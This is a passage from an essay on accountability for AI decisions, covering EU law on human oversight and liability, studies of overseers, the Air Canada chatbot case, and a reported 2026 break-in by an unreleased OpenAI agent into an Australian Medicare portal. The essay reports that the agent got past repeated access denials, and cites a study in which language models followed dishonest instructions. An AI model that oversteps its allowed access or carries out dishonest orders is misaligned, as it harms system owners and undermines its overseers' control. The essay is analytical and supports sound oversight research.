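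The harder question is what else would be lost if a machine took away the doctor's guilt. *Are we heading towards a post responsibility era* (Oxford Uehiro Centre, 2022) asks what would be so bad about a future with much less human responsibility, and distinguishes being open to praise or blame from other kinds of responsibility. Less blame in triage might be a relief to everyone, but losing the explanation would be worse, because the dead patient's family can reasonably ask why the other patient got the bed. Danaher's paper was reviewed for Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, by someone who had previously argued for closing accountability gaps. The reviewer admired how the paper questions the assumption that they should be closed, but noted that Danaher is more concerned with moral than with legal responsibility. A hospital could therefore spare its doctors the guilt and still owe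 the family an explanation, or even compensation.

Before the machine ranks any patients, somebody has to decide whether it should count age, life expectancy or order of arrival. One reason to set this rule in advance is that a committee deciding for patients it will never meet probably suffers less than a doctor choosing between two people at three in the morning. But a written rule that a nurse applies by hand would bring much the same relief, and the committee could explain it to the family. The committee might not be able to explain a ranking that the machine learned from past decisions.

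## The European rules that require a human overseer

A bank or hospital can assign someone to check software without giving them the time or authority to do it. The European Union has begun to regulate this work. Its data protection law restricts decisions that no person checks, and its AI Act will oblige companies and public bodies to put competent people in charge of the riskiest systems. A new directive also makes it easier to claim compensation when software injures someone. Together, these laws amount to a proposal for closing the responsibility gap by giving a person the control and knowledge that Matthias found missing, and by making companies pay for some harms whether or not anyone was at fault.

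### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on the contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

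The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, has considered whether this rule applies when a lender buys its scores from another firm and makes the final decision itself. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it called the factors and their weights a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

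The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to intervene, and OQ went to court. The German judges saw that she could be left unable to get an explanation from anyone. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the lender would have to explain the logic behind it, but it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but would have no duty to tell her. This is a moral accountability gap that came from the way two companies had divided their work and didn't depend on machine learning.

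In December 2023 the CJEU ruled that SCHUFA makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which the lender "draws strongly". The judges read "decision" broadly, partly because a narrow reading would leave people like OQ unprotected. They also relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan if the score is too low. SCHUFA therefore owes people meaningful information about the logic of its scoring, and may not score them unless one of the exceptions applies. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether a German statute on scoring supplied an exception.

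The ruling makes the firm that knows the reasons answerable for them, without finding that anyone at SCHUFA deserved blame. Trade secrecy remained an obstacle, which the CJEU addressed in February 2025 in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that a company must explain clearly how it actually used a person's data. If the company claims this would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

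The SCHUFA ruling is vulnerable because, as the legal site Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, the score is a decision only because of a factual finding about how banks use it. The judges did not say how often a lender would have to depart from the score before it stopped drawing strongly on it. A similar question arises when a bank runs its own model and has a clerk approve each refusal. European data protection authorities have said that a token human check does not take a decision outside Article 22, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. But if the clerk overturns three refusals in a hundred, the bank could argue that she makes the decisions. If it won, the other 97 applicants would lose their right under Article 22 to contest the result, which could leave them worse off than if no human had been involved.

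### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, imposes duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists among them credit scoring that can deny people a loan, software that sorts job applicants and some systems that control access to public services. According to the Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines state that having a person in the process does not in itself stop a system from being high-risk. A bank therefore cannot avoid these duties just by adding a clerk to the process, and it has to make sure that the clerk can do the job.

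Part of this duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, it must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults;
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much (automation bias);
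- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse what it produces;
- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

The provider can build these measures into the system or tell the organisation that uses it what to do. If a system identifies people at a distance from their faces or other physical features, the organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. That requirement does not apply to police, border, migration or asylum uses if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The exception can therefore remove the second check where a mistake could do the most harm, because a wrong match in those settings can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

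The second item requires the provider to help overseers remain aware of automation bias, but awareness may achieve little, as it may for radiologists. A provider could print a warning in the manual and claim to have met this requirement. The article also requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively, which would be harder for the provider to claim.

The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, has its own duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must:

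- use the system according to the provider's instructions;
- give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, report serious incidents, and suspend the system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed poses a risk;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them;
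- tell people when it uses a listed high-risk system to make a decision about them or to help make one.

National authorities will be able to fine a deployer that breaks these rules up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. Each member state decides how far it will fine its own public bodies. Any fine goes to the state, not to the person whose application the deployer mishandled.

Article 26 does not limit how many cases an overseer may handle, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. A court might reasonably decide that "support" includes enough time to read a file, but the text does not settle this. Banks can also meet the monitoring duty more easily, by following the internal governance rules in financial services law.

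### When the rules start

In July 2026 the EU delayed the rules on high-risk systems with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules for the listed uses had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Legal 500, lawmakers blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. They chose fixed dates, so the rules will apply even if the standards are late again.

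| What the rule covers | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Solely automated decisions (GDPR, Article 22) | Since May 2018 |
| Defective products, including software (Product Liability Directive) | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Listed high-risk uses such as credit scoring and recruitment (AI Act) | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices (AI Act) | From 2 August 2028 |
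| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities (AI Act) | By 2 August 2030 |

Unless it is meant for public authorities, a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date comes under these AI Act rules only if its design later changes significantly. A private bank that installs a scoring model in November 2027 and leaves its design unchanged may therefore never have to follow Article 14 or 26 for that model. An applicant the bank refuses in 2029 would still have her rights under Article 22 of the GDPR, if that article covers the bank's use of the score.

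The Omnibus also relaxed a general duty to train staff. According to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026), companies must now support their employees' understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level of it. Overseers of high-risk systems must still be competent and trained.

### Who pays for the harm

The AI Act sets duties but gives injured people no right to compensation. Their right to compensation comes partly from the new Product Liability Directive, which replaces a directive of 1985. A claimant has to show that a product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. The new directive expressly counts software, including AI, as a product, whether a company sells it inside a machine or runs it over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

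Several of its rules bear directly on Matthias's argument. When a court decides whether a product was defective, it must consider the product's ability to keep learning after its release. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes. If a lift learned to do something dangerous, its maker would have to pay for the harm, even if nobody could have predicted the error and nobody deserved blame for it.

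Manufacturers still have a defence if they can prove that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states may abolish this defence. It might protect the maker of a system that fails in a way nobody had imagined. I doubt it would often protect the maker of a system that errs in an unforeseen case, because engineers know that learning systems make such errors.

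The directive also lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has presented a plausible case. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows that this is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. These rules could have helped the plaintiffs in the Key Largo case, who needed a hacker to recover the car's data.

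The directive also treats shared fault differently from Florida, where the jury's percentages reduced the compensation Tesla owed to a third of the total. Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced because a third party, such as a careless driver or a radiologist, contributed to the harm. If brain-scan software was defective and the radiologist should have caught its mistake, the patient can claim the full amount from the software's maker. But she still has to show that the software was less safe than people are entitled to expect. A maker that had published its error rate would argue that everyone had expected one missed bleed in a hundred, using Simpson and Müller's tolerance level as a legal defence.

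The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data that the owner does not use for work. It does not cover purely financial loss. The woman who lost her largest customer because the bank refused her a van loan could not claim under it, and neither could someone whose benefit payments an agency wrongly stopped, unless the experience made them ill.

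In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which could have helped refused applicants who had to prove fault under national law. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about a high-risk system. If a claimant showed that a deployer had broken certain duties, for example by failing to monitor the system as instructed, the court could have presumed that this failure caused the system's output. A refused applicant could then have used the bank's breach of its oversight duties to support a claim. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Applicants can still claim damages for a breach of the GDPR, and national law may help them, but they have to prove the link between the breach and their loss themselves.

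### Can the overseer do the job?

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, thinks such requirements can do harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world and found two faults. First, people cannot do what the policies expect, because research shows that they are poor at judging when to follow an algorithm and when to overrule it. Second, the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. A government can adopt an algorithm it could not otherwise defend by promising that an official will have the last word. If the algorithm then does harm, the agency and the supplier can blame the official.

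Green would require the agency to show that an algorithm suits the decision at all, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case before the agency could use the algorithm. This shifts the question from whether an official was careless on a particular day to whether managers ever had reason to think she could catch the errors.

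To apply Green's test, we need to know what effective oversight is. Sarah Sterz and her colleagues proposed four conditions in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). The overseer must have enough causal power over the system and its effects, and suitable access to knowledge about the situation. She must also have self-control, so that her decisions are her own, and fitting intentions, meaning that she is trying to reduce the risks.

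The first two closely resemble the control and knowledge conditions. Sterz and her colleagues argue that an overseer is effective exactly when she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. If they are right, an agency cannot properly blame a well-meaning overseer for being ineffective, because whatever stops her from catching errors also excuses her for missing them. I think this is right about most errors that overseers miss because they are tired or badly informed, but an overseer can still be to blame for errors she could easily have caught.

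*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) examined how responsible people feel for an accident when an AI has limited their choices. The experiment recruited 280 people online and kept 274 after data checks. Each watched ten 40-second videos from a delivery drone that flew itself. After half a minute the drone got into trouble, for example because of bad weather, and an alarm signalled that the participant had to take over. Ten seconds later six possible actions appeared, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI blocked actions it judged unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could choose from six, four, two or one. In the first nine videos the AI never blocked the right answer. In the tenth the drone crashed whatever the participant did, and everyone then rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that they had been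 responsible for the crash.

| Actions left to choose from | Choices that saved the drone (first nine videos) | Felt responsible for the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Six, four or two | No significant difference between these groups | No significant difference between these groups |
| One | Significantly more than in every other group | Significantly less than in every other group |

People with a single option also felt less strongly that they had caused the crash or had known enough to foresee it. They rejected that option only 22 times in about 700 decisions. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between the groups. Ratings of the AI's responsibility differed between the groups with one option and with six, although the paper's abstract reports no change.

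Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. That may be so, but the tenth video suggests, more troublingly, that useless options can make people feel more responsible. No action could have saved the drone, yet the people with six options felt more responsible for the crash than the people with one. An agency could exploit this, even without meaning to, by giving its staff buttons that change nothing and letting them feel guilty about the results. The volunteers presumably had little experience of flying drones, and the study measured only their judgements about themselves, the system and its developer, so it does not show whether a manager or a court would blame them too.

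The AI's help made decisions more accurate only when it left the person nothing to decide. Faas and colleagues acknowledge that it is then hard to explain what purpose the person serves.

### Two hundred files

Suppose a caseworker at a benefits agency has to approve 200 software recommendations in an eight-hour day, which gives her 2 minutes and 24 seconds for each. The software recommends refusing 40 people and is wrong about 8 of them. She needs a minute to glance at a file and another 20 to check it properly. Only a proper check reveals an error, and it always does. In this illustrative case, how many errors she catches depends heavily on how the agency arranges her work.

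| How the agency arranges the work | Refusals she can check | Wrong refusals caught, on average |
|---|---|---|
| One caseworker glances at all 200 files | 14 | 2.8 of 8 |
| One caseworker receives only the 40 refusals | 22 | 4.4 of 8 |
| Two caseworkers share the 40 refusals | 40 | 8 of 8 |

Under the first arrangement she can work without a break and still approve about five wrong refusals a day. She has causal power over any one file if she can reverse a refusal without asking a manager. She lacks access to knowledge about most files, because she has seen only the software's recommendation and what she can read in a minute. Her self-control is doubtful by the 180th file, when she may be approving refusals out of habit. Her intentions depend partly on what the agency rewards. If it measures her by the number of files she closes, she has a reason not to look for errors, even if she joined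 to help people.

According to Sterz and her colleagues' account, she is not an effective overseer, and she is not to blame for most of the refusals she wrongly approves. She would be to blame if she found a refusal that was plainly wrong and approved it anyway to avoid the trouble of overturning it. The agency could have prevented some of the mistakes she is not to blame for by sending her only the refusals, and all of them by also hiring a second caseworker to share the work, as its managers could easily have worked out.

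Article 26 covers some of what the human overseer needs. Authority gives her causal power, and competence and training give her part of the knowledge. The article doesn't guarantee her time unless a court counts time as part of the required support. It also doesn't address her incentives.

Rules for overseers also assume that managers know which systems their staff use, since managers cannot appoint a trained overseer for a tool they don't know about. Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Lines*, interviewed 17 people about AI in British public services, which EU law does not govern. Some described council staff secretly putting internal case notes into public chatbots, and one said that more than a thousand people a month used ChatGPT on a council's network.

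### Why keep the requirement?

Defenders of mandatory oversight can say that Green's criticism fits other policies better than it fits the AI Act. Article 14 gives overseers the task of reducing risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, which include testing for accuracy, managing risks and checking the quality of training data. Practitioners quoted in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, also say that oversight is not meant to be a catch-all. A provider that sells a bad scoring model breaks the law even if a clerk reviews every score. On paper, this answers the charge that oversight excuses flawed systems, but a regulator with few inspectors may find it easier to check that an overseer exists than to check whether the model works.

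They can also say that the law has more than one purpose. Corrêa's *Better together* identifies several claims in the literature about how oversight supports fairness. One is that people can reduce a system's errors and bias, and another is that oversight makes somebody accountable because it assigns the job to people. The evidence that people are poor at catching errors does not refute the second claim. OQ's difficulty was that SCHUFA would not explain her score in detail and said that its customers made the decisions. A named official with power to reopen her case would have been useful to her even if that official predicted repayment no better than the software.

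This is a good argument about answerability, but it does not extend to blame. An official may be the right person to reopen the case and still not deserve blame for the original refusal, which she had only a minute to read. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that debates about human control usually concentrate on the professional who uses the system, when the central question is whether the person affected can understand, question and reshape the decision. On that view, the right to contest a refusal matters more than the caseworker's stop button, and an agency without enough staff time for both should spend it on appeals.

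I think the defenders' best reply is that a duty to provide competent oversight gives a regulator something to enforce against managers. Under such a duty, the agency that assigns 200 files may have broken the law, where otherwise it would only have made an ordinary staffing decision. An accused caseworker can also say that her employer never gave her the support the law required. Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025) propose in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* that developers plan for oversight before they build anything, by writing down where human judgement applies, who can override the system and how anyone will trace the decision afterwards. They tested their method mostly on students, so nobody yet knows how well it would work in a company.

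Whether managers are held accountable in practice depends on the evidence that regulators ask for. If the logs record when the caseworker opened and closed each file, they will show that she spent about two minutes on a decision that takes twenty, and that is evidence against whoever set her workload. The agency could also slip known errors into her queue and count how many she catches. This would meet much of Green's demand for proof that oversight works, and the agency would learn whether it does before anyone lost a benefit. The AI Act does not expressly require such a test, and an agency that suspects it would do badly has little reason to run one.

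## Companies that answer for their chatbots and agents

When a regulator fines an agency for overloading its caseworkers, the agency pays, and nobody has to show which manager was at fault. A company might answer for a machine's mistake in the same way when no individual there meets the conditions for blame. Air Canada tried unsuccessfully to avoid answering for its chatbot. OpenAI answered for one of its AI agents, but it chose when to do so and whom to tell.

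### Jake Moffatt's refund

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because a close relative has died. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Its answer linked to a page on the same website with the opposite rule, that the airline does not reduce a fare after the trip.

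Moffatt bought the ticket and another for the journey home, and applied for the refund within a week. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline still did not pay, so Moffatt took it to a small claims tribunal in British Columbia.

According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, interpreted this as suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". The argument fails on any reading. If the chatbot was a separate entity, it had no money and Moffatt could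 not sue it. If it was more like an employee, the airline would normally be liable for what it told customers in the course of its work. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything there.

Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customers a duty of care, that the information was wrong, that the airline gave it carelessly, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this cost Moffatt money. The airline pointed out that the correct rule was one click away. Rivers answered that customers have no reason to trust one part of a website more than another. He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The award seems to be $10 too low, because the two tickets cost $1,640.36 and Rivers wrote $1,630.36.

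Negligence is a kind of fault, but Rivers did not name anyone who had been careless. He did not have to, because the duty belonged to the company. The airline could have prevented the error by comparing the chatbot's answers with its own policy page, but it gave the tribunal no evidence that anyone had done so. It also did not say what kind of chatbot it used. *A Word of Caution*, by the law firm McMillan, notes that the decision leaves it unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all.

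That limits what the case can show about Matthias's learning machines. If a person typed a wrong rule into a chatbot, it is easy to infer that somebody was careless. If a language model answers a million questions and gets one wrong, the airline could argue, as Simpson and Müller do about the malaria drug, that a single failure does not prove that it fell below a reasonable standard. To support that argument it would need test records, which Air Canada did not offer. In an email to other law academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) calls the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. That is fair, but the ruling does help customers, who can complain to the company without finding out how its software works. Moffatt's loss was purely financial, so Europe's new product liability rules would not have covered it.

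Nobody explained why the chatbot gave that answer, or how many other bereaved passengers had received it and never complained.

### The agent in the Medicare portal

Unlike Moffatt, who knew that something had gone wrong, the Australian government did not know for almost three months that an AI agent had broken into one of its websites. An agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps on its own, such as searching websites and running code. This one was an unreleased OpenAI model without the safeguards the company puts on its public products, and somebody had set it to research medical spending.

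*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an article in the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | After failing to get non-public data from a health institute, the agent breaks into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system |
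| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, keeps for security tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security flaw |
| Nine days after the email | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials have learned of it |

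The portal denied the agent access several times before the agent found a way in, according to the German news agency report in Rhein-Zeitung's *Nach OpenAI-Vorfall*. OpenAI told the agency that the model had read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. The company said it had found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records.

OpenAI came across the incident while reviewing old training runs, after its agents had attacked the technology company Hugging Face in July. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. The chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear, according to *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026). Kwon said the company's response "was not good enough" and that OpenAI would support a legal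 duty to report such breaches.

He gave two reasons for the delay. OpenAI wanted to understand the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, and staff saw the break-in as a technical matter and looked for technical people to contact, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The second reason may explain why staff did not call a minister, but neither explains why OpenAI waited four weeks and then emailed a public inbox. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without that email.

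OpenAI could have prevented the break-in, or at least noticed it sooner. Kwon told the committee that the company now monitors training runs as they happen, with an alarm for unintended internet use. He said it had recently warned New South Wales of another breach within 48 hours. He also advised Australian organisations to protect their websites better. They probably should, but the portal's weakness does not excuse OpenAI, whose agent exploited it.

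So OpenAI did answer, in Duff's sense, by explaining itself and accepting criticism. But it did so voluntarily, and only because it had looked through its own records. It has since told more than 100 organisations around the world about similar incidents, and they too had to rely on the company to tell them.

### What Australia did next

OpenAI is not expected to face any penalty, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The article reports that the agent broke no current law and that the federal police had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime. Without an investigation, it is hard to establish that the agent broke no law. In October the government was still considering whether the hack had been illegal.

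On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. He announced a new regulator with the power to penalise AI developers, and rules that will require them to report incidents quickly, let independent experts evaluate their models and publish their safety plans. The government expects to put a bill to parliament in early 2027. It has not released the review's findings about what went wrong, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post that quotes the recommendations.

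The review also asked officials to consider a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm. UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of a report in The Guardian, says the offence could apply when a model caused harm that its developer had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was loaded". The offence would deal directly with Matthias's problem, because a prosecutor would only have to show that OpenAI had taken too little care with agents of this kind, even if nobody there foresaw that this agent would attack this portal.

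A reporting duty needs careful design, because a company that expects a penalty for what it reports has a reason not to look for incidents. The government is expected to give some protection to companies that report in time, but it has not yet set the deadline.

### Can a company be to blame?

Whether a company can deserve blame is a harder question than whether it can be made to pay. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a company can deserve blame. On their account, it forms beliefs and goals through its procedures and acts on them. It can be responsible if it faces a morally important choice, can understand and weigh the evidence, and controls what it does. These requirements are close to the control and knowledge conditions, applied to an organisation.

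List and Pettit argue that a company's beliefs can differ from those of the people who make it up, and an example adapted from one of Pettit's shows why. Three managers at an invented airline vote on whether staff should check the chatbot's answers every week. They agree that staff should do so if the chatbot makes serious mistakes, checks would catch them, and the airline can afford the checks.

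| | Serious mistakes? | Would checks catch them? | Affordable? | Check every week? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second manager | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third manager | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each manager has a consistent reason to vote no. But if the committee records a majority view on every question, the airline officially accepts that its chatbot makes serious mistakes and that it could afford to catch them, and then does nothing. No manager holds that combination of views. A passenger who got a wrong answer can fairly blame the airline more than she can blame any of the three managers. She could also blame the managers for using a voting procedure that produced this result, but that is a much smaller fault.

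Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. Its security team knew about the break-in, and the company had people who could have called a minister, but the staff who handled it thought of it as a technical problem. Each of them may have done their job reasonably well even though the company as a whole did badly.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List compares companies with AI systems, since both are nonhuman agents that pursue goals. He tentatively suggests that an AI system could one day be responsible too, if it could act on moral reasons. For high-stakes uses, he thinks regulators should allow autonomous systems only if engineers have made them capable of this or an arrangement transfers liability to somebody else. The first option would not have helped Air Canada, since nothing suggests that its website's chatbot understood its obligations to a grieving customer.

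One objection to blaming companies is that it lets individuals escape blame. A company can pay a fine out of revenue while the manager who caused the harm keeps her job. List and Pettit reply that a company's responsibility adds to its members' responsibility and does not replace it. They are right in principle, but a prosecutor who has settled with the company may not pursue individuals. In Tempe the opposite happened when the operator's conviction left Uber's decisions unexamined. Kwon spoke for a group when telling the committee what "people" at OpenAI had been thinking. The committee could not reasonably demand the name of a junior engineer, but it could ask which executive was in charge of telling the people affected.

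The other objection is that punishing a company punishes the innocent. A large fine may fall on shareholders who never heard of the chatbot, or on staff who lose their jobs. Staff have a stronger complaint than shareholders, who also take the profits. But their complaint counts more against very large fines than against blame itself. The $812 Air Canada had to pay was too small to harm either group. Regulators also have other tools, such as making a company give outside evaluators access or delay a release.

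### Asking for profit without asking for lies

Companies often give software a goal and let it work out how to reach it. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested how this affects people's honesty. Participants reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could make money by lying. Some reported the numbers themselves, while others had a machine report for them and instructed it in one of three ways.

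| How people reported | Share who stayed honest (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for what the machine should report after each roll | 75% |
| Chose the examples from which the machine learned | 50% |
| Set the machine's goal on a scale from accuracy to profit | 12–16% |

To cheat with the first interface, a participant had to write down that a one should be reported as a six. With the last, she only had to move a dial towards profit. Not having to put the lie into words seems to have made cheating easier. She could not fairly claim a responsibility gap afterwards, because she had chosen a setting that she knew would make the machine misreport some rolls, even though she did not know which ones.

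In further studies, people wrote instructions in ordinary language to either a person or a large language model. They did not always ask the machine to cheat more often than they asked the person, but the machines were far more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Safeguards reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it. One way a company finds out that a manager is asking for something wrong is that an employee refuses to falsify a figure. A company that replaces that employee with software may lose this warning.

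The sums were small and the participants were volunteers, so the percentages are little guide to how often managers cheat. The experiment also didn't test accidents, and there is no sign that anybody at OpenAI hoped its agent would break into a government server. Still, it suggests that to prevent both cheating and accidents, whoever sets a goal for a machine should also state which means are forbidden. If a company designs the controls so that its staff never have to do this, it shares the blame for what they then let the machine do.

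### Responsibility beyond the company

In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) thinks that arguments about liability leave out most of what responsibility involves, including duties and answerability. She supports laws on liability and human oversight, but like Green she doubts that overseers can always do the job. She argues that if nobody can understand the system, the overseer can at best explain why people are using it.

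Buddeberg takes the idea of co-responsibility from the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel. As members of a community who can argue with one another, people are jointly responsible for noticing problems, discussing them and making sure somebody has the task of dealing with them. This joint responsibility comes before any particular person's duty. Buddeberg also draws on the political theorist Iris Marion Young's claim that everyone who contributes to an unjust process, or benefits from it, shares responsibility for changing it. Young, writing about exploitation by companies, noticed that people in a long chain can excuse themselves by saying that they did not know, were working for someone else, or could do nothing alone. An engineer at an AI company could make the same excuses.

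Buddeberg herself argues that AI makes existing injustices worse, sometimes dramatically, so the public has to keep examining both the systems and the rules for them. Her account of the current rules contains an error that supports her point. She says that the EU adopted the AI Liability Directive in 2022 and that the legal framework has clearly taken shape, but the Commission only proposed the directive and later withdrew it.

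The standard worry about shared responsibility is that if everyone is responsible, nobody is. Buddeberg partly answers it by saying that co-responsibility does not replace individual responsibility, and that people bear co-responsibility in proportion to their power to act. On this view, Australians and their parliament shared the task, before June 2026, of asking what an AI company would have to do if its agents broke into somebody's computers. They had no rule ready. The legislature can fairly be criticized for that, but it does not excuse OpenAI for waiting four weeks, because the company did not need a law to see that the computers' owner would want to hear about the break-in.

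### A proof that some responsibility must go unassigned

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to have proved that in some systems of people and AI agents no fair division of responsibility exists. They require any division to meet four conditions:

- only those whose actions affected the outcome may bear responsibility for it;
- nobody's share may be larger than the probability with which they could foresee the outcome, given what they did and knew;
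- at least one share must be more than trivial;
- the shares must add up to 100%.

The proof applies to loops in which people and programs react to one another. For example, a trader sets limits, one program chooses trades within them, a second program reacts to those trades, and the trader adjusts the limits in response. Tibebu and Shemtaga also assume that the loop settles into a stable state, and that each program's behaviour is a mixture of what its supervisor would want and what the program computes on its own.

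They score each program's autonomy by multiplying how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve by the share of its beliefs that the supervisor cannot infer. A program with 0.875 on the first and 0.8 on the second scores 0.7. They argue that if every program in the loop scores at least 0.7, nobody in the loop can foresee certain results with a probability above 0.3, because everyone's forecast depends on a program they can only partly predict. Under the second condition, nobody may then bear more than 30% of the responsibility. Three members can therefore bear at most 90% between them, but the last condition requires 100%.

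| System (smallest loop has three members) | Lowest autonomy score | Most that each can bear | Most that all three can bear | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic with AI advice | 0.175 | 82.5% | 247.5% | None |
| Trading firm | 0.621 | 37.9% | 113.7% | None |
| Same firm, more autonomous programs | 0.700 | 30% | 90% | 10% |

In general, the problem arises in a loop of *n* members when the lowest score exceeds 1 − 1/*n*, which is about 0.667 for three. The figures for the clinic and the trading firm are hypothetical. Tibebu and Shemtaga also checked the formula on 3,000 randomly generated systems, but they acknowledge that this shows only that the model is internally consistent. They conclude that audits and oversight boards cannot close the gap unless the programs also become less autonomous.

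The second condition is the first to question. Suppose a man throws a brick off a roof in the dark without looking, with one chance in a thousand of hitting somebody asleep below, and he kills her. The second condition limits his responsibility to 0.1%, but the fourth gives him all of it because nobody else acted. The conditions therefore contradict each other even without AI or a loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga's claim that a fair division always exists below their threshold assumes that everyone's limits add up to at least 100%, but here they add up to 0.1%. Most people would say that the man is fully to blame because he knew he was taking a serious risk for no reason, however unlikely the death was. The same looser standard of foresight makes the bank's manager responsible for the refused loan.

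The fourth condition is also doubtful because it treats responsibility as a fixed quantity, like the percentages the jury had to divide between Tesla and McGee. Courts sometimes hold each of several wrongdoers liable for all of a harm they caused together. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite this practice to support their condition, but it fits better with the view that two people can each be fully responsible.

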